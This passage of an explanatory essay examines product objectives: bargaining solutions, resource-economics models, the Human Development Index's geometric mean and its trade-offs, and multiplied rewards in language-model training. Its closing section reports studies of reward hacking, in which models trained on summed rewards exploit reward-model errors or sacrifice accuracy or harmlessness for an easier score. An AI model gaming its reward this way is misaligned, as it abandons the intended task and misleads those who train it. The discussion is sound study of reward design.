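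Its conclusion fails too. If $x$ ranges from 0.01 to 1, then $y$ can be as high as 10,000, and with equal weights the conclusion would guarantee each value half of its maximum, which is 0.5 for $x$ and 5,000 for $y$. No reachable outcome comes close, since $y$ is only 4 when $x$ is 0.5. Missing an impossible target is not a fault of the product, but there are reachable outcomes that are much better for $x$ than the one it selects. At about (0.046, 464), each value has 4.6 percent of its maximum, whereas the product selects (0.01, 10,000), where $x$ has 1 percent of its maximum and $y$ has all of its own.

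The rule that selects (0.046, 464) is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an alternative to Nash bargaining that maximizes the smallest fraction any party gets of its own maximum. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, studies both rules on sets that need not be convex, and describes a family of rules with these two at its extremes. The rules in between also multiply fractions of maxima, but their weights vary with the outcome. If all the weight moves to whichever party has the smallest fraction, the weighted product equals that fraction, which is what the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximizes. Fixed weights can't shift in this way as a value becomes neglected.

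Bargaining theorists usually justify convexity by assuming that the parties can randomize over outcomes. Nakamura drops the assumption to cover cases where randomization is invalid or prohibited. Alternating between two outcomes can sometimes justify convexity instead, as when two villages take turns using a well, but not when one of the outcomes is permanent, such as draining a wetland.

When the set of possible outcomes is not convex, avoiding an exact zero can also conflict with guaranteeing each person a share. Ebadian and colleagues give an example, for another purpose, with three people and only two possible outcomes. The first outcome gives them utilities of (1, 1, 0), and the second gives them (0.1, 0.1, 1). Maximizing the product selects the second, because the zero makes the first outcome's product zero. Two people then get a tenth of their maximum, well below the one-third that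 equal weights would guarantee them on a convex set. If the first outcome gave the third person 0.02 instead of zero, its product would be 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the second. The first outcome would then be selected, and the third person would get 2 percent of their maximum.

### A floor when the other values have ceilings

On a frontier like $y = 1/x^2$, maximizing the product pushes $x$ towards zero because $y$ can grow without limit. If the other values have upper limits, gains in them can make up for only a limited loss in $x$, so maximizing the product keeps $x$ above some positive minimum, whatever the shape of the feasible set.

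Let $V_0$ be the score of some outcome known to be reachable, and let $M_j$ be the highest level that each other value $j$ can have. The selected outcome scores at least $V_0$, since otherwise the product would have selected the known one. Its score is $x_i^{w_i}$ multiplied by the contributions of the other values, and those contributions are at most $M_j^{w_j}$ each. Therefore

$$x_i^{w_i} \ge \frac{V_0}{\prod_{j \ne i} M_j^{w_j}}$$

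The limit of 10,000 that earlier kept a value from falling below 1 was an instance of this formula.

Suppose every value has a score between 0 and 1, as reward scores for language models often do, and some outcome scores 0.5 on everything. With equal weights, $V_0$ is 0.5 and all the ceilings are 1, so $x_i^{1/n}$ is at least 0.5 and the floor is $0.5^n$. That is 0.25 for two values but only about 0.001 for ten. Nine perfect scores and a score of 0.001 have a higher product than ten scores of 0.5. The floor rises quickly if there is an outcome that scores higher than 0.5 on everything.

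| Balanced outcome | Floor with 2 values | Floor with 5 values | Floor with 10 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every value | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 on every value | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 on every value | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The protection depends largely on how good the best balanced outcome is. If an available outcome scores 0.9 on all ten values, maximizing the product won't select an outcome in which any value scores below 0.35. But if the best balanced outcome scores only 0.5 on each, one of the ten values may fall almost to zero.

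Ceilings also protect values when the objective is a sum. If each value has a ceiling of 1 and some available outcome scores 0.9 on both of two values, the highest sum is at least 1.8, so neither value can fall below 0.8. The product guarantees only slightly more, 0.81. The gap is larger with more values. If an outcome scores 0.9 on each of ten values, its sum is 9, which nine perfect scores and a zero can match, while the product still guarantees each value about 0.35.

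The floor is a worst case that assumes all the other values can reach their ceilings together, which may not be possible. On $y = 1/x^2$ with $y$ capped at 10,000, comparing with (1, 1) gives a floor of 0.0001 for $x$. The product is actually highest at $x = 0.01$, because $y$ reaches its cap there and cutting $x$ further doesn't increase $y$.

The builder of the objective can also cap a value by not counting it above some level. If $y$ counts only up to 100, the product on this frontier is highest at $x = 0.1$. The language club could decide how many conversation partners are enough for a member and stop counting any beyond that number. Setting the cap requires judging how much of one value is enough, which people may have hoped to avoid by using the formula.

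The floor under a value falls as the ceilings on the other values rise. With two equally weighted values, doubling the ceiling on one halves the floor under the other. With ten, doubling the ceilings on nine of them divides the floor under the tenth by 512. If the ceiling reflects what people can currently produce, economic growth will lower the floor year after year. Without any ceiling, the product provides no floor, though some other averages, including the harmonic mean, still do.

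### The "essential" resource that can dwindle

The economics of exhaustible resources has a well-known example of a product in which one factor is indispensable but can still shrink towards zero. In 1974 several economists, including Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow, and Joseph Stiglitz, published work on whether an economy that depends on a finite stock, such as oil, could keep its people's consumption from falling. Solow's *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* had first circulated as a working paper in 1973. In *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources* (1974), Stiglitz considered three forces that could offset the shortage: technical change, returns to scale, and the substitution of capital, such as machines and buildings, for the resource.

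Substitution is the force that bears on products. Let $K$ be the amount of capital and $R$ the amount of the resource used each year. With a fixed workforce, and leaving out constants, output is

$$Q = K^a \cdot R^b$$

This is the same Cobb–Douglas formula, here describing what an economy produces rather than what somebody wants. The exponents act as weights, and the trade-off again depends only on their ratio.

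Dasgupta and Heal set aside the possibility of discovering a substitute, such as a way of harnessing solar energy, and reason that an exhaustible resource then poses a problem only if it is in some sense "essential" to production. Stiglitz defined the word exactly in a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, edited by Smith (1979). A resource is essential if production requires some of it. Equivalently, a curve joining the combinations of capital and resource that yield the same output never reaches the point where the resource is zero. Under $K^a \cdot R^b$ the resource is essential, because output is zero without it.

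Yet output can stay constant while $R$ falls towards zero, as long as $K$ grows enough. If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, about a third of a percent more capital offsets a 1 percent fall in the resource flow. Multiplying capital by 10 multiplies output by $10^{0.3}$, or about 2. Dividing the resource flow by 1,000 divides output by $1000^{0.1}$, which is the same number. So ten times the capital makes up for losing 99.9 percent of the resource flow, and a hundred times the capital makes up for losing all but a millionth of it.

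This is good news for an economist worried about oil, because oil matters only for what people make with it. But if $R$ were something people valued for itself, such as an area of old forest, then by the same arithmetic gains elsewhere would fully make up for its near-disappearance. Being "essential" gives $R$ less protection than the word suggests, because it rules out only a value of exactly zero.

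### Why capital's exponent must be larger

Even if the resource can be replaced at any one moment, the stock is finite, so total use over all future years cannot exceed what is in the ground. Whether use can stay within that limit depends on which exponent is larger.

Suppose capital, output and the yearly resource flow all start at 1, with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. Each year people consume 90 percent of output and invest the rest in new capital, which never wears out. After $t$ years capital is $1 + 0.1t$, and keeping output at 1 requires a resource flow of $(1 + 0.1t)^{-3}$. The total over all future time is

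$$\int_0^\infty (1 + 0.1t)^{-3}\,dt = 5$$

A stock equal to five years' use at the initial rate is therefore enough to sustain this consumption forever. After 90 years, capital has grown tenfold, the resource flow has fallen by 99.9 percent, and the 1 percent of the stock that remains is enough for all later use.

In general, the required flow shrinks in proportion to $K^{-a/b}$. When capital grows by a constant amount each year, the total is finite only if $a > b$. If $a = b$ and the rate of investment is the same, the stock of five years' use would run out after about six and a half years. In the chapter in Smith's volume, Stiglitz gives $a > b$ as the condition for a constant population to sustain its consumption, and calls this case the most interesting because the economy survives even though the resource is essential.

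The result is fragile because it requires capital to grow without limit. Suppose that 5 percent of capital wears out each year and that people consume half of output. The other half can maintain at most 10 units of capital, since replacing 5 percent of 10 units takes 0.5 a year. With capital limited to 10 units, the resource flow cannot fall below 0.001 without lowering output, and no finite stock can supply a fixed flow forever. The stock in this example would last for thousands of years, but the same limit on capital that would have protected a valued forest eventually prevents investment alone from sustaining consumption. Steady technical progress could sustain it permanently.

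### The objection from physical limits

Herman Daly and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who both contributed to *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered*, rejected this way of modeling resources. According to the book's foreword, they disagreed "completely" with Stiglitz and argued that physical laws make natural resources essential to human well-being, so conventional models need substantial changes. The resource is also essential in $K^a \cdot R^b$, but the two sides differ over how little of it is enough. In the example above, each unit of the resource yields a thousand times as much output after 90 years as it did at the start, and the formula puts no limit on further improvement. A better oven can reduce wasted flour and fuel, but it cannot make a thousand loaves from the flour needed for one.

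Stiglitz's chapter does not deny such limits, but it sets aside problems arising from the laws of thermodynamics because it is concerned with the more immediate future. It also lists several conditions for a resource problem to be serious: the resource must be essential, scarce relative to current use, and impossible to renew or recycle; it must have no substitute, now or later; and there must be a point beyond which nobody can use it more efficiently. Daly and Georgescu-Roegen would say that physics guarantees such a point, but using the Cobb–Douglas formula means assuming there is none.

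It would therefore be a mistake to read the model as evidence that 99.9 percent of any real resource is replaceable.

 

The outcome depends on how easily capital can replace the resource when little of it is left. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Under Cobb–Douglas it is always 1. The resource isn't essential if the elasticity is constant and greater than 1, but if it is constant and below 1, adding capital soon does little to raise output. For example, with an elasticity of one half and equal weights, output is the harmonic mean of capital and the resource flow, so it cannot exceed twice the resource flow, however much capital there is.

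Observing an economy that still has plenty of the resource can't settle which case applies. As Stiglitz points out in Smith's volume, substitution that is easy today may become very difficult once the resource is scarce. The opposite error is also possible, since scarcity may push producers to adopt a completely different technology that hardly needs the resource. Anyone who uses a product to protect a value has the same difficulty with the frontier, because the trade-offs near zero decide whether the value survives, and those are usually the ones people have the least experience with.

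## The Human Development Index after its switch to a product in 2010

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990 as a broader measure of a country's progress than national income. This widely used index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. UNDP used the arithmetic mean of the three until 2010 and has used the geometric mean since then, which makes the index a product objective with three equal weights. Its trade-offs near zero can be calculated from published data, because one country had an income barely above the level that counted as zero.

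### How the index works

UNDP first puts each quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, using a fixed lower and upper bound:

$$I = \frac{\text{actual value} - \text{lower bound}}{\text{upper bound} - \text{lower bound}}$$

For income, the natural logarithm replaces each of these numbers, so an extra dollar adds less in a rich country than in a poor one. Schooling has two parts, the average number of years that adults spent at school and the number that a child starting now can expect. The HDI is then

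$$\text{HDI} = (I_{\text{health}} \cdot I_{\text{education}} \cdot I_{\text{income}})^{1/3}$$

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin as an example. Its life expectancy of 60.8 years is 40.8 years above the lower bound of 20, out of a possible 65, so its health index is 0.628. With 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, its HDI is 0.515. An arithmetic mean would have given 0.525, so the switch makes little difference to the score of a fairly balanced country.

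The bounds have changed since 2010. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the earlier ones.

| Quantity | Bounds in the 2010 report | Bounds in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 20 to 83.2 | 20 to 85 |
| Average schooling of adults (years) | 0 to 13.2 | 0 to 15 |
| Expected schooling of children (years) | 0 to 20.6 | 0 to 18 |
| Income per person (dollars, adjusted for local prices) | 163 to 108,211 | 100 to 75,000 |

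The two pairs of income bounds use dollars of different years. UNDP now describes the lower bounds as "natural zeros". It sets the life expectancy bound at 20 because no country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below that, and the education bounds at zero because societies can subsist without formal education. It sets the lower income bound low because official figures for the poorest economies miss a lot of what people grow and make for themselves. In 2010 the lower income bound was an observed figure, Zimbabwe's income in 2008.

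Anand quotes the reasons UNDP gave in 2010 for switching to the geometric mean. UNDP said that "poor performance in any dimension is now directly reflected in the HDI" and that the dimensions were no longer perfect substitutes. It also argued that the new method captures how well rounded a country's performance is, and that changes in any dimension should not go unnoticed.

The first of these reasons is weak because, as Anand points out, the old index also directly reflected poor performance, since a low number lowers an arithmetic mean too. The point about substitutes is better, though it applies to the rescaled indices and not to years and dollars. The old index already used the logarithm of income, so a dollar made up for less lost life in a rich country than in a poor one.

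Alkire and Foster (2010), in *Designing the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index (IHDI)*, a background paper for the 2010 report, give a more technical reason. Because the product is scale invariant, researchers need not worry much about the choice of scale. This is an advantage in setting the upper bounds, since raising the maximum life expectancy from 83.2 to 85 lowers every country's health index by the same percentage and leaves the ranking unchanged. Under an arithmetic mean, the same change would reduce the weight of a year of life. But moving a lower bound can change the ranking even under the product, because it shifts the zero point of the index.

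### How many dollars make up for a year of life

Let $L$ be life expectancy, $Y$ income per person and $Y_0$ the lower bound for income. Apart from constants, the index depends on the product of $L - 20$, the education index and $\ln(Y/Y_0)$. The weights are equal, so a 1 percent rise in $\ln(Y/Y_0)$ offsets a 1 percent fall in $L - 20$.

One year is a fraction $1/(L-20)$ of the life expectancy that counts. One extra dollar adds about $1/Y$ to the logarithm, which is a fraction $1/(Y \ln(Y/Y_0))$ of it. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the extra income per person that makes up for one year less of life:

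$$\frac{Y \, \ln(Y/Y_0)}{L - 20}$$

The amount of income depends only on the country's income and how far the country is above the two lower bounds, not on schooling or the upper bounds.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra yearly income per person would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in each country's 2010 HDI. The amount was lowest in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, at $0.51, or less than 0.3 percent of income. A policy that raised yearly income there by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by a year would have increased the country's HDI. The next lowest amount was $5.51 in Liberia, or 1.7 percent of income. In the richest countries it was about $9,000, and rich countries in general could give up about 10 percent of their income for an extra year of life without lowering their HDI.

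Under the arithmetic mean, the corresponding amount is

$$Y \cdot \frac{\ln(Y_{\max}/Y_0)}{L_{\max} - 20}$$

With the 2010 bounds, the old formula values an extra year of life expectancy at 10.3 percent of income in every country, or about 18 dollars in Zimbabwe. So the old formula also put a lower dollar value on life in poor countries, but only in proportion to their income.

The ratio of the new amount to the old one is $I_{\text{income}}/I_{\text{health}}$. With the bounds held fixed, the switch therefore lowered the monetary valuation of longer life in any country whose income index was below its health index. Ravallion found that the valuation fell in all but eight of the 169 countries. Equatorial Guinea, with its high income and short lives, is a clear exception. Its valuation was 16 percent of income, the highest share of any country.

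### Why life was so cheap in Zimbabwe

In the 2010 report, Zimbabwe's income was 176 dollars per person and the lower bound of the income scale was 163 dollars, so its income index was about 0.01. Its life expectancy of about 47 years gave it a health index of about 0.43.

In effect, the product counted 13 dollars of Zimbabwe's income and 27 years of its life expectancy. Losing one of those 27 years reduced the total by a twenty-seventh, so increasing the 13 dollars by a twenty-seventh, or 48 cents, would offset it. Taking the logarithm of income raises this to 50 cents, and rounding in the published incomes can account for the remaining cent in Ravallion's figure.

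A little extra income could also have offset larger losses in life expectancy. If life expectancy had fallen from 47 to 33.5 years, the health index would have halved, and doubling the income index would have restored the score. That would have required raising income by 14 dollars, to 190. If life expectancy had fallen to 22.7 years, at which most children would die young, an income of 351 dollars would have been enough.

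Now suppose that income had instead fallen by less than 4 percent, from 176 to a little over 169 dollars. This would have halved the income index, and life expectancy would have had to rise by 27 years, from 47 to 74, to make up for it.

The product worked as designed here. Zimbabwe's income was the value closest to zero, so the formula gave each extra dollar a large weight relative to life expectancy. An extra year of life therefore counted for little when measured in income. A product protects the value nearest to zero at the expense of the others, which here included how long people live.

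Improvements in health also counted for little. Zimbabwe's HDI was 0.14, the lowest in the world, followed by the Democratic Republic of the Congo at 0.24. Anand reports Ravallion's calculation that, with income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to draw level. The HDI is a geometric mean of three numbers, so raising it from 0.14 to 0.24 by changing only one of them requires that number to grow about fivefold. Zimbabwe's life expectancy was 27 years above the lower bound of 20, and that gap would have had to grow to about 134 years. By the same arithmetic, raising income alone to about 240 dollars would have been enough.

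Anand also cites a result from Satya Chakravarty, an economist who has proposed a different index, that 50 more years of life expectancy would have raised Zimbabwe's HDI by less than 0.1. The rise is about 0.06 under the HDI's formula and would have been about 0.26 under an arithmetic mean with the same bounds.

When one index is exactly zero, improvements in the others do not change the score. Anand gives the example of a country with indices of 0.5 for health, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income. If its health index rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0. UNDP had wanted no change to go unnoticed, but a country in this position could add decades to its people's lives without affecting its score.

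### What happens when the lower bound moves

The lower bound for income, 163 dollars, does not mark any change in living conditions in Zimbabwe. The table shows what the trade-offs would have been with other lower bounds, for a country with an income of 176 dollars and a life expectancy of 47 years. The last column gives the life expectancy that would make up for a fall in income from 176 to 171 dollars.

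| Lower bound for income (dollars) | Extra income that makes up for one year less of life (dollars) | Life expectancy that makes up for losing 5 dollars (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.70 | 47.2 |
| 100 | 3.69 | 48.5 |
| 150 | 1.04 | 52.9 |
| 163 | 0.50 | 63.2 |
| 170 | 0.23 | 180 |

Raising the lower bound on income from 100 dollars to 170 cuts the value of a year of life to about a sixteenth. Offsetting the country's loss of 5 dollars would take another year and a half of life with the bound at 100 dollars, and more additional years than anyone has ever lived with the bound at 170.

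The score is also sensitive to the lower bound on income. If UNDP had set that bound at 100 dollars in 2010 and kept the upper bound, Zimbabwe's HDI would have been about 0.27 instead of 0.14. Other countries' scores would also have risen, but by smaller percentages, because their incomes were further above the lower bound.

The lower bound for life expectancy works in the opposite direction. A bound of 40 years would put Zimbabwe only 7 years above the level that counts as zero, and would raise the value of a year of life there from 0.50 to 1.93 dollars. Anand suggests 40 years as a lower bound, but for an arithmetic mean, where the choice of zero matters much less. With a geometric mean, the two lower bounds largely determine how many dollars a year of life is worth in the poorest countries.

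Taking the lower bound from the data makes it likely that the weakest candidate will get a zero it doesn't deserve, as warned earlier. The zero point for income was the lowest national income on record, Zimbabwe's in 2008, so Zimbabwe's income that year would have scored exactly zero. The country's income was still close to that level when UNDP published the index.

UNDP has also had to work around zeros in related indices. Its Gender Inequality Index uses geometric means too, and in 2010 UNDP recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1 percent. Anand asks why UNDP chose 0.1 rather than 0.01 or 0.001. The choice matters because, in a geometric mean of two equally weighted numbers, replacing 0.1 with 0.001 would divide the result by 10.

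The inequality-adjusted HDI has the same problem. Alkire and Foster's basic proposal takes a geometric mean over people as well as over dimensions, so a single person with no income would bring a country's score to zero. To avoid this, UNDP replaced zero and negative incomes with a small positive one and added a year of schooling to everybody's record before measuring inequality. These adjustments are reasonable, but the values UNDP chose now help determine how much a zero lowers a country's score.

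### The exchange rates in today's index

The current lower bound of 100 dollars is further below the incomes of the poorest countries, particularly as a dollar at 2021 prices buys less than one at the prices used in 2010. For Benin, with an income of 3,806 dollars, the formula implies that a year of life is worth about 340 dollars, or 9 percent of income. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) lists Türkiye with a life expectancy of 77.2 years and an income of 34,507 dollars, so a year of life there is worth about 3,500 dollars under the formula, or 10 percent of income. Both figures are much less strange than the one for Zimbabwe in 2010.

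UNDP has moved the zero point for income away from the countries it measures, so such low values for a year of life no longer occur. They would return if a country's measured income collapsed to near the zero point. With an income of 110 dollars and a life expectancy of 60 years, the formula would value a year of life at 26 cents.

The upper bound now matters as well, because UNDP does not count income above 75,000 dollars. Nine countries exceeded that level in 2023, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore. In those countries, no further rise in income can make up for a fall in life expectancy. The guarantee is weak for Benin, which is far below all the ceilings. If its schooling and income both reached their maximum, the country could keep its present HDI with a life expectancy of about 29 years.

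A small gain in schooling can offset a large loss of life expectancy in the index, for the same reason that a small gain in income could in Zimbabwe. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2010) found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. Adults in Benin have an average of 3.2 years of schooling, and one more year would raise the education index by about 8 percent. Under the current formula, this would raise the HDI as much as about 1,170 dollars more per person, or more than three extra years of life. Benin's HDI would therefore rise slightly if adults gained one year of schooling but lives became three years shorter.

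In 2010 UNDP combined the two schooling figures in the education index with a geometric mean, but it now uses an arithmetic mean. It explains that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school. Under a product, the low figure for adults, which a government can do little about today, would make progress with children count for less. This is close to Anand's complaint about health and income, and here UNDP judged perfect substitution the better choice.

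### Rodríguez's defence and Ravallion's answer

Ravallion's working paper started a public argument. In a blog post, the economists Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi repeated his finding that a year of life was worth 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest. Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, replied that the critics had misread it.

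Rodríguez argued that the old index made no sense as a guide to priorities. If an HIV epidemic devastates a country's health, improving health should become a higher priority there, but under perfect substitution it does not. With a product, the dimension in which a country does worst relative to its other dimensions counts most. He acknowledged that this causes the trade-offs that troubled the critics.

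The product does respond to an epidemic in the way he describes. In a country with Zimbabwe's income, a fall in life expectancy from 60 to 47 years would have raised the value of a year of life by about half, from 34 cents to 50. But both amounts are tiny, because income is still far closer to its zero point than life expectancy. A country can end a serious health crisis and gain almost nothing on the index if another dimension is even nearer to zero.

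Rodríguez's other argument was that the HDI measures capabilities, Amartya Sen's term for what people are able to do and be, rather than welfare. On this view, the 17,000-fold gap means that income contributes far more to capabilities in a poor country, where it buys food, shelter and clothing, than in a rich one, where its contribution is "infinitesimally small". He saw no reason to read the gap as the value of longevity.

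The logarithm of income explains part of the gap. Income in the richest country was 460 times that in the poorest. The arithmetic mean also used the logarithm, so it would have made a year of life worth 460 times as much in the richest country. The switch to a product added the remaining factor of about 37. The logarithm hardly matters near the lower bound, since without it the figure for Zimbabwe would have been 48 cents instead of 50.

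In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion similarly pointed out that the weight on longevity itself had fallen, substantially so in poor countries. He also found Rodríguez's position inconsistent, because how easily one dimension can substitute for another is a matter of trade-offs, and UNDP could hardly object to the old index's trade-offs while dismissing questions about the new ones.

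He is right about this, whatever the index measures. If it measures capabilities, the formula still implied that an extra 52 cents of income a year would expand a Zimbabwean's capabilities more than an extra year of life would. It would be hard to find a theory of capabilities that supports this. The better defence would have been that the figure for Zimbabwe was an artefact of the lower bound, but that would have meant admitting how much the index depended on that bound.

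Rodríguez and Ravallion also disagreed about whether the switch made Africa look worse. Rodríguez calculated that sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 62.3 percent of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1 percent under the old one, a difference he considered minor. Ravallion replied that the revision was sizeable for countries with a low HDI, which are disproportionately African. Both can be true, because a regional average doesn't show how much the switch lowered the scores of countries with one very low dimension. Zimbabwe would have scored a little over 0.3 under an arithmetic mean with the same bounds, more than twice its published score.

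Anand objects to the product on ethical grounds. Under the old index, an extra year of life added the same amount to any country's score, which he defends as a matter of the "universality of life claims". Under a product, an extra year adds less where income and schooling are low. With today's bounds, one more year adds 0.0042 to Benin's HDI and 0.0050 to Türkiye's, while an arithmetic mean would add 0.0051 to both. These differences are not trivial, since the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026).

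It seems odd for a measure meant to draw attention to poor countries to rise less for them than for rich ones after the same improvement in health, though someone who cares about capabilities might reply that a longer life offers fewer opportunities to a person with no schooling and no money. Anand recommends going back to the arithmetic mean.

### The Chakravarty index and its rankings

Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw in the old index, but he thought UNDP could have removed it without using a product. He preferred an index that Chakravarty had published in 2003, which applies diminishing returns to each dimension separately and then adds up the results. *A reconsideration of the tradeoffs in the new human development index* starts from an explicit requirement that trade-offs be imperfect and derives an index that ranks countries the same way as Chakravarty's.

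One version averages the square roots of the three rescaled numbers. In Anand's example, raising the health index from 0.5 to 0.8 raises this average from 0.45 to 0.51, even though income scores zero. A country gains more from improving a dimension in which it is doing badly, as Rodríguez wanted, but the gain doesn't depend on how it is doing in the others.

The index that Ravallion proposed also drops the logarithm of income, because its formula already includes diminishing returns. With square roots and the 2010 bounds, a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been worth about 29 dollars, or 16 percent of income, which is more than 50 times its value under the product. That value would still fall towards zero as income approached the lower bound, but more slowly than under the product.

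Rodríguez complained that Ravallion offered no ethical reason for giving up the special treatment of income. The objection has some force. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, compared the two approaches and found that the Chakravarty indices clearly have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but the HDI produces more sensible rankings of countries.

The treatment of high incomes may be one reason. Suppose one country has an income of 40,000 dollars and a life expectancy of 80 years, and a second has twice the income and the same schooling. With square roots and no logarithm, the second country needs a life expectancy of only 53 years to match the first country's score. With the HDI's formula and the same bounds, it needs 73. An index that gives life a sensible value in the poorest countries can thus let very rich countries make up for short lives with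 money, and most countries are much closer to the situation in this example than to Zimbabwe's.

Zambrano proposes identifying the axioms (the formal requirements behind each index) that lead to the unintuitive trade-offs and rankings, and building an index without them. The public would help decide the trade-offs, so the number of dollars that can make up for a year of life would be chosen explicitly instead of resulting from the formula and its bounds.

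## Product rewards in the training of language models

Countries rarely try to maximize their HDI, but training repeatedly adjusts a language model to raise its score. If the scoring formula lets a small gain in one value offset a large loss in another, the model's answers are likely to reflect that trade-off.

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a language model that can already write fluent answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and separate reward models or simple checks score each answer for qualities such as helpfulness, safety, correctness or length. A formula, usually a weighted sum, merges the scores into one reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. With equal weights, an answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety earns as much as one that scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and training favors whichever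 score is easier to raise. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the merging, since fixed weights turn very different sets of scores into the same number.

Training a model on a sum of rewards can greatly reduce its performance on one of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, trained a mathematical reasoning model on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for short ones. The average answer shrank from 2,212 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 834, but average accuracy on four tests fell from 47.8 to 33.2 percent. On one set of competition problems, it fell from 50 to 8.3 percent. The researchers avoided this loss without multiplying the rewards together. They standardized each reward separately and lowered its weight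 as its average neared its maximum. Accuracy was then 49.9 percent, with answers about as long as under the plain sum.

### Multiplying probabilities with a log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each score first, which turns the sum into a product. Their reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. In such a model, the difference $z$ between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person prefers the first, through the sigmoid function

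$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of three points gives 0.953.

For each quality they choose a reference answer, and they call an answer good on that quality if a person would prefer it to the reference. If $z_i$ is the answer's score on quality $i$ minus the reference's score, the new reward is

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(z_i) = \log \prod_i \sigma(z_i)$$

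Adding the transformed scores therefore ranks answers by the product of their probabilities of being good on each quality. If the judgments on different qualities are independent for any given question and answer, this product is the probability that the answer is good on all of them. Wang and colleagues call the result a logical AND.

The reward uses a logarithm because training exponentiates it. Developers usually penalize a model for moving away from its original behavior, and the ideal result of such training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{u/\gamma}$, where $u$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. When $\gamma$ is 1, this factor is the product of the probabilities that the answer is good on each count. The trained model then behaves as if the original model's answers had been filtered to keep only those that were good on every count.

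Suppose one answer has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two qualities, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Adding their raw scores (the log-odds) gives about 4.4 for both, so a plain sum ranks them equally. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the other, so training favors the balanced answer with a reward 1.8 times as large.

The independence assumption matters if two rewards measure nearly the same thing. Two probabilities of 0.5 multiply to 0.25, but without independence the chance that both judgments are favorable could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. For politeness and friendliness it would probably be close to 0.5, and the product would in effect count one quality twice.

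### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using dialogues in which people had marked the more helpful or the more harmless of two answers. They used scores from two small reward models for training and evaluated the results with a larger one that was not used in training. An answer counted as a win if it scored above the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the method with a weighted sum of the raw scores, for which they tried nine weights and kept the best.

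The transformed reward won more often than the weighted sum, both in reinforcement learning and in a simpler test in which the original model wrote up to 191 answers and the reward picked one. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores were also closer together. The paper plots the comparison but gives no exact win rates.

The transformed reward's lead over the weighted sum was largest when training had moved the model far from its original behavior. By then, the model trained on the weighted sum was reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in the reward models. The log-sigmoid reduces hacking even with a single reward, because it gives little credit for raising an already high score, so some of this lead may not come from multiplying. Clearer evidence for multiplying comes from the simpler test and from short training, where there was little hacking and the transformed reward still did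 better.

The result also depends on the reference scores. When helpfulness was the only reward, applying the log-sigmoid without first subtracting a reference score led to worse performance than using the raw reward. Wang and colleagues use reference scores in place of weights, since a higher reference score for helpfulness maintains the incentive to improve it for longer. As with the lower bounds of the HDI, whoever chooses these scores determines the trade-offs.

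The win rate does not distinguish between failing answers that are slightly below the median and those that are far below it. It shows that the product reward yields more answers that are fairly good on both criteria, but not how harmful the remaining answers are.

### What the "logical AND" allows

A sigmoid never reaches zero, so no answer with finite scores has a product of exactly zero. The only firm guarantee of a product objective, that a zero on one value makes the whole product zero, therefore never applies, and good enough scores on other values may make up for any failure.

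Far below the reference, $\log \sigma(z)$ is almost equal to $z$, and Wang and colleagues describe the transformed reward as linear there. Weak scores therefore compensate for each other much as they do in a plain sum. Suppose one answer is 5 points below the reference on both harmlessness and helpfulness, while another is 9 points below on harmlessness and only half a point below on helpfulness. Their transformed rewards add up to about −10.01 and −9.97, so the second answer ranks slightly higher despite its much lower harmlessness score.

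| Scores relative to the references | Probabilities of being good | Product | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−5, −5) | 0.0067 and 0.0067 | 0.000045 | −10.01 |
| (−9, −0.5) | 0.00012 and 0.38 | 0.000047 | −9.97 |

The product ranks the second answer higher, as a plain sum would, although that answer is about 54 times less likely to be harmless. This ranking makes sense if all harmful answers are equally bad, because the second answer is slightly more likely to be good on both counts. The ranking is harder to defend if a lower score means more serious harm.

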